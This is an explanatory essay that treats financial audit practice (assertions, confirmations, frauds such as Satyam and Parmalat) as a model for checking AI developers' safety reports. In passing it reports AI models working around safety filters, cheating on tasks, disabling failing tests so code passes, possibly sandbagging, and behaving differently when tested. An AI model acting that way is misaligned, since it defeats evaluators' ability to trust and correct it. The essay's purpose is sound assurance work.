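# The financial audit opinion as a template for signing off AI systems as safe

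## What does an auditor's signed opinion say, and why compare it with approving an AI system?

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts. The firm then signs an audit opinion, which states whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company's finances in all material respects. "Material" means large or serious enough to matter to a reasonable reader's decision. Listed companies publish the opinion with their yearly accounts, and outsiders rely partly on it when they lend the company money or buy its shares.

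Anyone who must approve the training or release of an advanced AI system is in a similar position. Most of the evidence that the system is safe comes from the company that built it, and AI systems produce a growing share of that evidence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made the comparison with auditing while studying how outsiders could trust claims about AI. Its *Financial Assurance* (2024) calls the financial system an "obvious referent" and describes audits as reviews of claims that management has already certified. Some of the enthusiastic comments it quotes come from PwC, which sells audits.

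### Who prepares, who examines, who relies

A company's management prepares its accounts, an auditor examines them, and shareholders, lenders and other creditors rely on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of US listed companies and inspects their work. Under its standard *AS 1000*, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. The international equivalent, IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, adds that an audit does not relieve management of its duties, so management is still responsible for a false figure that the auditor misses.

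Outsiders cannot check a company's accounts themselves. A small shareholder can't walk into the warehouse to count the inventory, or call the company's bank to ask for the balance. Contracts and ledgers are confidential, often for good commercial reasons, and reading them takes training. So one audit firm checks the accounts on everyone's behalf. The company pays the auditor, but under the PCAOB's *AS 3101* the auditor must address the report to the shareholders and the board of directors.

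The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, oversees the PCAOB and approves its standards and budget. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards, which the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional body, wrote the general standards that the PCAOB adopted in 2003 and has since replaced with AS 1000 (Federal Register, 2024).

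### From acceptance to signature

Before accepting an audit, an auditor must get management to acknowledge that it is responsible for the accounts and for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or detect errors and fraud in its own reporting. Management must also agree to give the auditor all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff.

The auditor next assesses risk by studying the business to judge where its accounts are most likely to contain a misstatement, a difference between what the company reports and what it should have reported. Estimates and complex calculations are more likely to be misstated than simple items. For example, a company may overvalue inventory that a new technology could soon make obsolete. When a misstatement is more likely, the auditor must accept less risk of missing it and therefore needs more persuasive evidence.

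The auditor then tests controls. For example, a company might forbid the employee who approves a payment from also recording it, and the auditor checks whether people followed that rule during the year. If the controls worked well, the auditor can do less direct checking of the figures, but must always do some, because employees can collude and a senior manager can override almost any procedure. At many US listed companies, the auditor also gives a separate opinion on the controls.

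The auditor tests the figures directly by watching the stock count, writing to customers to ask what they owe, and comparing a selection of recorded amounts with the documents behind them. The auditor then weighs the uncorrected errors, judges whether management's estimates are reasonable, and decides whether there is enough evidence to give any opinion.

Finally, the firm signs the report, which gives the date, the city, and the year the firm began auditing the company. The report also describes any "critical audit matters", which are matters that required especially difficult judgment from the auditor. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one. The auditor may not describe these matters in a way that plays down its responsibility for the opinion.

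### Four possible outcomes

An auditor gives an unqualified, or "clean", opinion after obtaining enough evidence and finding the accounts fair. In the PCAOB's model wording, the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects, the financial position of the Company", in conformity with a named accounting framework. The auditor has judged the accounts against that framework and offers no view on whether the company is well run or will survive.

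In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair except for a named problem. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* gives the example of a company that left certain lease obligations off its balance sheet. The auditor describes the omission, gives its effect in dollars and vouches for the rest. The PCAOB requires the opinion to contain the word "except" or "exception" and considers "subject to" too weak. An auditor can also qualify an opinion because evidence on one item was missing.

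An adverse opinion means the auditor has concluded that the accounts as a whole are not fair. In the PCAOB's example, a company values its property by appraisal and ignores deferred taxes. The resulting errors affect its inventory, property and profit figures, and are too widespread for a single exception clause to cover.

In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because they couldn't do enough work to form one. The standard example is a company that never counted its stock. If the company blocks important work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, so that management can't get a clean opinion by withholding awkward evidence. An auditor who already knows that the accounts are materially wrong may not issue a disclaimer to avoid saying so.

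An auditor who disclaims an opinion must not list the procedures the team completed, or vouch for individual items while declining to vouch for the whole. The PCAOB worries that such details would overshadow the disclaimer. The same worry applies to AI evaluations, because a long list of completed tests reassures readers whether or not the tests support a conclusion.

### Reasonable assurance, and what the public hears

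A clean opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to a suitably low level. Neither AS 1000 nor the international standard defines "low" as a percentage.

IFAC gives several reasons why auditors don't claim certainty. Accounts contain estimates that no amount of extra checking could settle. Auditors have no power to search and aren't trained as experts in forged documents. Readers also want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Most audit evidence is therefore persuasive rather than conclusive, and finding a material misstatement later does not by itself show that the auditor broke the standards. This doctrine is convenient for auditors, but it seems right provided they also respect its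 rule that these limits never excuse settling for less than persuasive evidence.

The public tends to expect more. Carl Liggio, a lawyer for the accounting firm Arthur Young, wrote about an "expectation gap" in 1974, and the complaint returns with each big collapse, including Enron's and Wirecard's. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% picked the right description of an auditor's role. This figure probably overstates the public's ignorance, because one of the wrong answers, that an auditor "verifies" that accounts have no material mistakes, is nearly right. The gap is clearer in other answers. About 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job as they should, and 35% expected auditors to always detect and report any fraud.

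ACCA divides the gap into three parts, and the IAASB drew on the division when it consulted on the problem in the IAASB's *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial Statements*:

- The knowledge gap lies between what the public thinks auditors do and what they actually do.
- The performance gap lies between what auditors do and what the standards require of them.
- The evolution gap lies between what the standards require and what the public wants.

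The division matters because each gap needs a different remedy. Explaining audits better does nothing about auditors who ignore the standards.

Professional investors appear to have a more accurate picture. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Annual Institutional Investor Survey* (2026), about nine in ten said they relied heavily on audited accounts, and the Center reports that investors do not look to these accounts for predictions or guarantees. In its *Institutional Investor Survey Q1 2025* (2025), 41% of the 100 investors surveyed held senior management most responsible for fraud at a listed company, and 12% the external auditor. The Center represents the audit profession, so it has an interest in these results. But ACCA found something similar among the public. Of those who knew the auditor's role, 46% accepted the current limits on finding fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought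 that auditors verify accuracy.

The gap between what an opinion says and what people think it means would probably be wider for AI safety than for financial audits. Few people have read an opinion on AI safety, and "safe" sounds much more like a promise about the future than "presented fairly" does.

### The AI case

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety reports on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, usually as a "system card" or "risk report". In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave this overall assessment of the risk that the model would take harmful actions its developer never intended: "Very low, but higher than for previous models." In audit terms, this is a statement by management because the developer wrote it, even though it reads like an auditor's conclusion.

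AI models generate some of the evidence behind such statements. Anthropic reported the results of an "automated behavioral audit" of a later model, Mythos 5.1, in which AI models probed the new model and graded its conduct. Some of the results were unfavorable. The model cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5, and internal monitoring caught rare cases of it working around safety filters.

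At the end of this process a human has to approve or refuse. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), gives reasons to doubt that having a human there is enough. It lists automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's own outputs. It also warns that AI systems may produce more than people can realistically review. The paper discusses oversight of AI systems in general, but someone reading a thick file of AI-generated safety evidence is exposed to the same weaknesses.

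People outside the developer are in the shareholder's position, or a worse one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. It argues that publishing everything would not solve this, since many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and it calls for independent auditors with deep access to non-public information. At present, developers who grant such access usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, whereas a financial auditor gets management's agreement to full access before starting. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the developer only at the highest level,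 and the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, it would be a stretch to say that an outside AI review offers reasonable assurance in the financial sense.

The main counterparts are these:

| Financial audit | AI safety | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Developer | Closely |
| Accounts | Safety report | Partly: accounts follow a shared, detailed framework |
| Internal controls | Safeguards and testing procedures | Loosely: controls protect the reporting, while safeguards mainly prevent harm |
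| Auditor | Outside reviewer | Only where the reviewer has independence and access |
| Investors and lenders | Users, regulators, insurers, the public | Partly: the public bears risks that it never chose |

The table has no row for the decision to train or release an AI system because auditors make no equivalent decision. After an adverse opinion, a company keeps trading until its lenders, shareholders or regulators act. In an AI sign-off, a named person or body approves the training or deployment itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a paper proposing machine-readable permits for AI systems, criticizes AI audits because they "produce reports, not licenses". Financial audits also produce reports, but nobody considers this a defect because investors decide how to act on them.

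A company's accounts can be fair and still show that it is in deep trouble. Similarly, a safety report could deserve a clean opinion for accurately describing a model that is too dangerous to release. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and limited it to a defensive cybersecurity program with a small set of partners. An outside auditor could have vouched for the system card without judging that decision.

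An approver also can't disclaim an opinion, as an auditor can. When there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a system is safe, the approver still has to say yes or no, even if the no is only for now. The approver also has to consider the risk of refusing a safe system as well as the risk of approving an unsafe one. IFAC's definition of audit risk leaves out the risk of condemning sound accounts, which IFAC treats as ordinarily insignificant, but wrongly refusing a safe and useful AI system could deprive people of large benefits.

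It also matters whether a reviewer works for the developer, as the staff who approve a release do. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on selecting external reviewers and giving them access. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers.

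The nearest financial equivalent to an employee who approves an AI release is a director who approves the accounts before publication, not an auditor. The PCAOB asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment, and an employee whose pay depends on the developer's success would have trouble passing that test. Employees can still ask for the original evidence and reject what is less than persuasive, as an auditor would, but outsiders shouldn't read their approval as an independent opinion.

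## How can a claim that an AI system is safe be split into parts that can be checked?

Nobody can check the claim "this model is safe" directly, because no single test covers everything it implies. Auditors have the same problem with "these accounts are fair", so they split each significant figure into assertions, the specific claims that management makes by publishing the figure. They test each assertion separately because any one can be false while the rest are true.

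### Five claims in one figure

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, groups management's assertions into five categories. Suppose a company reports that customers owed it $5 million on December 31. The table lists what management claims by publishing that number and one way to test each claim.

| Assertion | What management claims | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Customers really owed this money on December 31 | Write to customers and ask what they owed |
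| Completeness | No customer's debt is missing | Start from shipping documents and look for each sale in the ledger |
| Valuation or allocation | $5 million is a fair figure for what the company will collect | Check how overdue the debts are and whether the late payers have good credit |
| Rights and obligations | The debts still belong to the company | Look for agreements that sold them or pledged them to a lender |
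| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts label and explain the debts properly | Compare the notes to the accounts with the accounting rules |

A good result on one test is little evidence for the other claims. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, an auditor should normally ask customers directly what they owe, or look at records kept by a knowledgeable outsider. A customer's reply is good evidence that a debt exists. *ISA (UK) 330*, a standard from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), notes that it is weaker evidence that the company will collect the money. A customer can agree that it owes $40,000 and then go bankrupt before paying.

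International auditors use a more detailed list. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), the British version of the international standard, separates the year's transactions from the balances at the end of the year and gives six assertions for each. The additions include accuracy, classification (whether staff put an item in the right account) and cutoff (whether they put it in the right period). If a company books a sale on December 31 but ships the goods on January 2, the sale is recorded in the wrong year, even though the customer and price are real. The usual test, according to the study notes *Completeness assertion for sales and receivables*, is to compare shipping documents from around the year end with the accounting records.

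Auditors don't have to use either list. The FRC lets them word the assertions differently if they cover every aspect, and the PCAOB accepts another set if it is good enough to identify the ways the accounts could be materially wrong. So it is acceptable to write a new list for a new kind of report.

### Why direction matters

Suppose an auditor picks 50 sales from the ledger and looks for the order, the dispatch note and the invoice behind each one. If management invented a sale, the auditor will struggle to find genuine papers for it. But an unrecorded sale can't be among the 50, because it isn't in the ledger. To find it, the auditor has to start with customer orders or dispatch notes and trace them to the ledger.

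ACCA makes the same point to its exam candidates with factory equipment. An auditor can check whether the listed machines exist by picking some from the company's register and going to look at them. The auditor can check whether the register is complete by picking machines on the factory floor and looking them up in it. Neither test can replace the other, even though both compare the same register with the same machines.

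ACCA's *Audit Monitoring Review* describes auditors who checked the supplier debts in the ledger against invoices when they should have been looking for debts missing from the ledger. It suggests looking for them in payments and invoices from after the year end.

Whether to worry more about overstatement or understatement depends on which would make the company look better. Managers who want to look successful have reason to overstate what customers owe them and understate what they owe others. A developer likewise has reason to understate incidents in a safety report, because it looks better with fewer of them.

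### Twelve incidents in 10,000 runs

Suppose a developer's safety report contains this sentence: "In 10,000 test runs, the model took unauthorised actions in 12 and sabotaged none." In each run, the model works alone on a software task and has access to files and tools that its instructions forbid it to use. Using any of them counts as an unauthorised action. Sabotage means deliberately damaging the work while appearing to do it. The quoted sentence contains at least five assertions.

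The developer's first claim is that the test runs happened and used the model it is about to release. A reviewer can check this by tracing some of the runs in the results table to their full transcripts and computer logs, then comparing the tested model's identifier with that of the release version. The identifiers need comparing because genuine runs could have come from an earlier version. OpenAI gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the final checkpoint (the finished version) of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation.

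Cutoff matters here too. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15. It would therefore have left out an incident on July 20 even if nobody was hiding anything.

The developer is also claiming that it left out no runs or incidents. To check this, the reviewer has to work forward from the log of every job that the developer's computers launched to the table of results. Suppose the log lists 10,400 runs, and staff dropped 400 of them as technical failures. If 30 of those 400 contained unauthorised actions, the true rate is 42 in 10,400, or 0.40%, more than three times the published rate. Dropping runs can be reasonable, since a crashed run may provide no useful information, but it can change the measured rate. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated problem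 runs.

The grading also has to be right. A person or another AI model read each transcript and decided whether it contained an unauthorised action. An expert can check this by regrading some transcripts without seeing the original marks. As in a ledger audit, the result depends on which records are checked. Rereading the 12 flagged runs can reveal only false alarms, and any incident that the grader missed is among the other 9,988. Graders can also disagree about how to classify an action. If the model switched off a failing software test so that its code would pass, one grader might call that an unauthorised action and another might call it sabotage. Unless the developer wrote down a definition beforehand, it would be hard to say which grader was mistaken.

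A fourth assertion is that the developer tested the model at its full ability. A model that runs out of time halfway through a task may stop before the point where it would have overstepped, so a clean transcript from that run is weak evidence of safety. The reviewer can repeat some runs with more time and better tools, and can read the model's reasoning for signs that it held back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes such a check on OpenAI's GPT-5, in which an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of the model cheating.

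Finally, the reviewer checks word by word that the claim matches the definitions and the counts. "Sabotaged none" is a stronger claim than "our graders found no sabotage", and only the weaker one follows directly from the test. Small differences in definition can matter a lot. In its standard tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI checked whether the model's final response broke the rules, but in its simulated conversations it measured the share of all responses that complied. A conversation of 20 responses in which only the tenth breaks a rule would pass under the first measure and score 95% under the second. A stricter developer could count the whole conversation as a failure.

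*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the STREAM reporting standard to check this sort of disclosure for chemical and biological tests. It finds that developers could easily improve their reports by copying each other's reporting practices, although developers in general seem to neglect some aspects.

METR already uses something close to a list of assertions. During its evaluation of GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Lucas Sato of METR says that METR redacted the checklist's details and specific wording from the public report, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how good the checklist was.

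A reviewer needs more than the developer's answers. Under PCAOB rules, questioning a company's staff is never sufficient evidence for an assertion by itself. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) went further than a questionnaire. METR read an unredacted draft of the report and followed up on its arguments by obtaining more nonpublic evidence, some in writing and some verbally. All of this evidence still came from the developer, which affects how far a reviewer can rely on it.

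### Why completeness is the hardest

Of the five assertions in the example, completeness is probably the hardest to test, partly because, as Whittington, Zulinski and Ledwith (1983) observed, it is the only financial assertion about items outside the population that the auditor is examining. An auditor who samples sales from the ledger may find a false one, but could check the entire ledger without learning anything about the sales missing from it.

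Whittington and colleagues also complained that the professional literature explained the concept adequately but gave little practical guidance. Nearly forty years later, SAICA, the South African institute of chartered accountants, still described finding the right source for these tests as "challenging". It said automation had made this harder, because many of the manual records auditors used to start from have disappeared.

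Management can't fill the gap by promising that nothing is missing. Under a 1986 interpretation that the PCAOB kept until 2010, such promises were not enough, even combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's controls. Where serious omissions were possible, the auditor also had to run tests such as checking "related populations", meaning other records in which a missing item would show up. For unpaid bills, these include suppliers' statements and payments made after the year end. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill calls this the search for unrecorded liabilities. It often succeeds because suppliers want to be paid and will keep sending reminders whether or not the company recorded the debt.

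Nobody outside the developer is waiting for the result of a deleted test run, as a supplier waits for payment, and the run took place on computers that the developer controls or rents. The better comparison is with a business that takes most of its revenue in cash. The 1986 interpretation gives casinos and some charities as examples, and warns that auditors may struggle to get enough assurance about them without relying on internal controls. The FRC has a similar rule for companies whose transactions leave no record outside their own IT systems. If direct checks of the figures can't provide enough evidence, the auditor must test the controls.

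A useful control for test runs would be software that numbers every run at launch, before anyone knows the result, and stores the numbers where the testing team can't delete them. A missing run would then leave a visible gap in the sequence. SAICA notes that it is harder to tell whether a set of documents is complete when they aren't numbered sequentially. An outside cloud provider's bill could also help by showing how much computing the developer bought, but it might not reveal a small omission. If 400 of 10,400 runs were missing, the difference would be under 4% of the total, which could easily be attributed to crashes and repeated jobs.

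Even a perfect log would show only that these were all the runs of this test. The developer might have tried five tests and published only the most flattering one, or its staff might have seen the model take unauthorised actions during ordinary work. SAICA says the auditor must identify what should have been in the accounts and start from there. Accounting rules specify this in great detail for debts, but safety reports have no shared rulebook of similar detail, so a reviewer may have no agreed basis for calling a test or an incident missing.

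Completeness, meaning whether the developer has reported every test run, seems a more basic problem than whether the tests drew out the model's full ability. The developer's attempts to draw out that ability are also test runs, and it could leave out the embarrassing ones. Full ability is arguably harder to check, since no log records what a model could have done but didn't. But a reviewer with access to the model can run it again with more time or different tools and learn something from each attempt, while no rerun will recover a deleted transcript.

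### Where the financial list fits badly

The audit category "rights and obligations" has no good counterpart in a safety report, which has no balance sheet. Auditors use the category to establish that a company owns or controls its assets and owes its debts. One could stretch it to cover a developer's promises, such as a commitment to keep a monitoring system switched on, but those are mostly claims about future conduct.

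Valuation only partly carries over from financial audits to AI systems. An auditor can check management's estimate of what customers will pay against detailed accounting rules, and later against the money received. A transcript grader's judgments can at least be checked against a written definition. For a model's full ability, there is no shared rule and no later event that reveals the true level. An evaluator can only compare an estimate with the best result anyone has got so far.

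The financial list, in turn, has no assertion that the thing being examined behaved normally during the audit. Inventory doesn't change when someone counts it. The nearest equivalent is part of a sentence in AS 1105, about how being observed may affect the way people carry out a procedure, which limits what an auditor can learn from watching them. An AI model might also behave differently under test, so this point probably deserves its own assertion in AI safety.

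### From a true report to a safe system

Suppose the safety report passes all these tests, users start a million runs a day, and the 0.12% rate holds in actual use. That would mean 1,200 unauthorised actions a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on how serious the actions are and what stops them. Checking the sentence about the 10,000 runs won't settle either question.

Engineers in other industries split safety claims into checkable parts by using safety cases, structured arguments that each cover a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how to apply safety cases to frontier AI, says the industries that have adopted them include healthcare and high-rise building safety. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a safety case as a hierarchy of claims, in which concrete evidence supports the lowest claims and those claims support the ones above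 them.

In the running example, "12 in 10,000" would sit near the bottom of the safety case. The claims above it might be that the model rarely exceeds its permissions and, separately, that monitoring catches it when it does. The top claim would be that the model is safe to use as a programmer inside a particular company. Testing the assertions is a way to check whether the figure is true, while the safety case is the argument that the figure, if true, is enough to support the top claim.

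*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "assertion-based" for claims that assert safety directly. The term can mislead readers who know it from auditing, where assertions are much narrower and mostly concern what would count as evidence in the paper's scheme.

The same true figure can also support different arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes an "inability" argument, that a system can't cause harm, from a "trustworthiness" argument, that it could but can be trusted not to. Zero sabotage in 10,000 runs is compatible with both. It gives almost no support to a "control" argument, that the system could cause harm but its developer has contained it, because runs without any sabotage don't test whether the safeguards can stop it.

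Writers on safety cases call anything that weakens or invalidates a safety argument a "defeater". *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists incomplete evidence, incorrect assumptions and unforeseen interactions between systems among the sources of defeaters. An auditor's completeness test would help with incomplete evidence, but it would do little about a mistaken assumption that the test tasks resemble real work.

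METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports cover both kinds of question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor" under separate headings, and finds that the report generally represents its evidence clearly. A major criticism in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic could have made this mistake even if it had reported every fact correctly. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. An assertion test could confirm that people gave the reported answers, but not that those answers were reliable.

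A safety case still needs the assertion tests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes how to attach probabilities to the claims at the bottom of an argument, but those probabilities need a basis, which the tests can provide. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five assertions behind "12 in 10,000". If the assertions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The real chance may be somewhat higher, because a careless or dishonest developer is likely to get several of them wrong at once.

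## What is evidence worth when the audited party produced it?

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it did not consider its own measurements of the model's capabilities robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Those scores may well be right, but they came from the company under assessment, and financial auditors have detailed rules about how far they can rely on such evidence.

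### How auditors rank evidence

In AS 1105, the PCAOB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. An auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. Fifty internal memos that all take their numbers from one unchecked spreadsheet are worth about as much as the spreadsheet.

Quality depends partly on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got hold of it. The PCAOB gives these general rules:

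- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else.
- Original documents are more reliable than photocopies or scans, whose reliability depends on the controls over the copying.
- A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

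Auditors use information from the company in every audit, because the company holds most of the records about its own business. Before relying on that information, they have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. For example, an auditor might use the company's list of overdue debts to judge how many customers will pay. The auditor would first have to check the dates on the list against the invoices and make sure nobody had left out the worst debts.

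Management's own statements are the weakest evidence. The auditor must obtain them in a signed letter but can't accept the letter in place of other evidence.

The same ranking works reasonably well for AI safety evidence. A full transcript of a test run is better than a line in a results table, and a transcript the reviewer copies from the server is better than one the developer emails. The first rule is hard to apply because it isn't obvious who the knowledgeable outsider would be.

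### McKesson & Robbins

American auditors began to insist on outside evidence after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins came to light in December 1938. According to the American Institute of Accountants' (1939) summary of the testimony, the company had reported $44.3 million of inventory and $25.8 million owed by customers at the end of 1937, but about $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the debts did not exist.

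Four brothers allegedly ran the scheme under assumed names. Three were inside the company, one of them as its president, and the fourth was outside it. They invented a foreign trade in crude drugs, using dummy firms as the suppliers, the sales agent and the financial house that collected the money. The company's ordinary bookkeepers recorded these deals alongside the genuine ones.

The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They compared the debts with invoices, shipping papers and records of later payments, and everything matched because the papers were fakes too. They obtained signed certificates from company officials about the quantity and condition of the inventory. But they didn't write to the customers. They had suggested it to the president, who asked them not to, and they decided it was unnecessary because the accounts seemed to be in excellent condition and the sales agent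 had guaranteed the company against losses of up to $900,000. The agent was one of the dummy firms, and even a genuine guarantee would have covered only a tenth of the missing $9 million.

The profession changed its rules within a year. The first of the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), dated October 1939, made it generally accepted procedure, where practicable and reasonable, for auditors to attend the stock count and to write directly to customers about what they owed if those debts were a significant part of the company's assets. Until then, most auditors had done these things only by arrangement with the client or when they thought a particular case required it.

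It isn't clear that the new rules would have caught this fraud. Before 1935, the drugs were supposedly in a warehouse in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and a stock count there might have exposed it. After that, the Canadian suppliers supposedly held the drugs, and the auditors received forged confirmations from those suppliers by mail at the auditors' own offices. Letters to the customers might have come back undelivered, or the conspirators might have answered those as well. At the hearings, the SEC's lawyers asked whether auditors should check that their client's trading partners exist. The 1939 statement partly addresses this by requiring further inquiries when inventory held by outside custodians makes up a significant share of a company's assets.

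### A bank confirmation, step by step

An external confirmation is a written reply that an auditor gets directly from a third party. The current US standard, the PCAOB's AS 2310, applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB replaced the old version after inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations and after enforcement cases against auditors, some of whom had lost control of the confirmation process.

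Suppose a company reports $80 million in an account at a bank. The auditor would confirm it like this:

1. The auditor chooses which accounts to confirm, based on an understanding of how the company manages its cash. Management doesn't choose.
2. The auditor identifies someone at the bank who would know the balance, and makes sure that the address is right. The auditor also considers any sign that the bank has a reason to give a misleading answer.
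3. The auditor writes the request. It can state the $80 million and ask whether the bank agrees, or it can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may produce better evidence, but fewer people bother to answer one. The auditor should also consider asking about loans and guarantees.
4. The auditor sends the request straight to the bank. An electronic service can carry it, but not if the company is able to override the service's controls.
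5. The bank replies straight to the auditor. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again, and must treat the request as unanswered if nothing arrives. A reply by telephone alone also counts as no answer.
6. The auditor looks for signs that someone intercepted or altered the exchange, such as an unfamiliar return address, a missing signature, or a reply without any trace of the original request.
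7. If the bank reports $60 million, the auditor investigates whether the difference points to a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls, or both.
8. If the auditor can't get a reliable reply, another procedure has to take its place, such as viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website.

For cash held by a bank or other third party, the auditor must either ask the holder to confirm the balance or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outsider. The auditor can't just ask the bank to reply only if it disagrees, because silence could mean that the bank agrees or that nobody opened the letter.

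If a client's staff send the auditor's request to the bank and collect the answer, they can forge it. Auditors may still be tempted to let them help, because most of the work is clerical and the staff know whom to write to at the bank and can chase a late reply.

### Satyam and Parmalat

That is roughly what happened at Satyam, an Indian technology company. The PCAOB (2011) found that Satyam's auditors, two Indian affiliates of PwC, relied on management to send the confirmation requests to the banks and return the supposed replies. This violated the PCAOB's standard and the auditors' own audit plan. Accounting Today's *SEC Charges PwC Affiliates with Aiding Satyam Accounting Fraud* reports that management used the confirmations to hide a scheme that inflated the company's cash by about $1 billion.

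India's securities regulator put the non-existent balances at 5,040 crore rupees (50.4 billion), according to The Quint. Satyam claimed to have more than a third of this at one New York branch of the Bank of Baroda in September 2008. The regulator found that the auditors never asked the branch for independent confirmation in eight and a half years. Satyam's auditors treated other clients the same way. The SEC found that staff at PwC's Indian affiliates "routinely relinquished control of the delivery and receipt of cash confirmations" to the companies they audited, and rarely, if ever, followed up with the banks.

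More money was missing at Parmalat, an Italian dairy group. The SEC's *Complaint* alleges that Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary, claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. The account did not exist, but Bonlat's auditors certified its 2002 financial statements based on a forged confirmation. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* adds that the company's finance chief admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented and its account statements fabricated. It also alleges that the group overstated its net worth by about €13.3 billion. Just Food cites an Italian newspaper's report that the forger used a scanner to reproduce the bank's logo.

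The fraud was exposed in December 2003 after Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, wrote to Bank of America. The bank answered that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the earlier document was false, as Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports. The procedure worked once a question reached the real bank and its answer came back. Wirecard's auditors later had similar trouble with cash in trustee accounts.

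Auditors have known since 1939 that they should ask outsiders directly, and the rule seems sound, but frauds have evaded it in two ways. At Satyam, the auditors gave up control of the exchange with outsiders. At McKesson & Robbins, they apparently received the letters properly, but the senders were part of the scheme. Any equivalent rule for AI would have to guard against both problems.

### When outside evidence passes through the company

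Auditors now receive much of their outside evidence as files that pass through the company first. A treasurer might download a bank statement, convert it to a spreadsheet and upload it for the auditor. The bank is independent, but the treasurer could easily have changed a number before uploading the file.

Before 2024, the PCAOB's standards had no specific instructions for handling such files, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The PCAOB added them in paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which covers fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For calendar-year companies, the paragraph first applies to the audit of their 2026 accounts.

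The auditor has to find out who supplied the information, how the company received, stored and processed it, and any changes it made. The auditor then tests either whether the company modified the information and what effect that had, or the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it. A change can be accidental, as when converting a statement to a spreadsheet cuts off a column. The new paragraph doesn't weaken the rule for cash, so the auditor still needs a confirmation or direct access to the bank's records, though the treasurer's file may be useful for other tests.

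This would be a good rule to copy for AI safety reports. Suppose a developer hires an outside laboratory to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, and gives the approver the laboratory's report as a PDF. The laboratory may have done good work, but the approver doesn't know whether the developer removed an appendix. Asking the laboratory for its own copy would settle that in a day. The approver should also ask what the contract stopped the laboratory from testing or publishing, just as financial auditors have to consider how a third party's restrictions and disclaimers affect the reliability of what it provides.

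### Who could play the bank for an AI developer?

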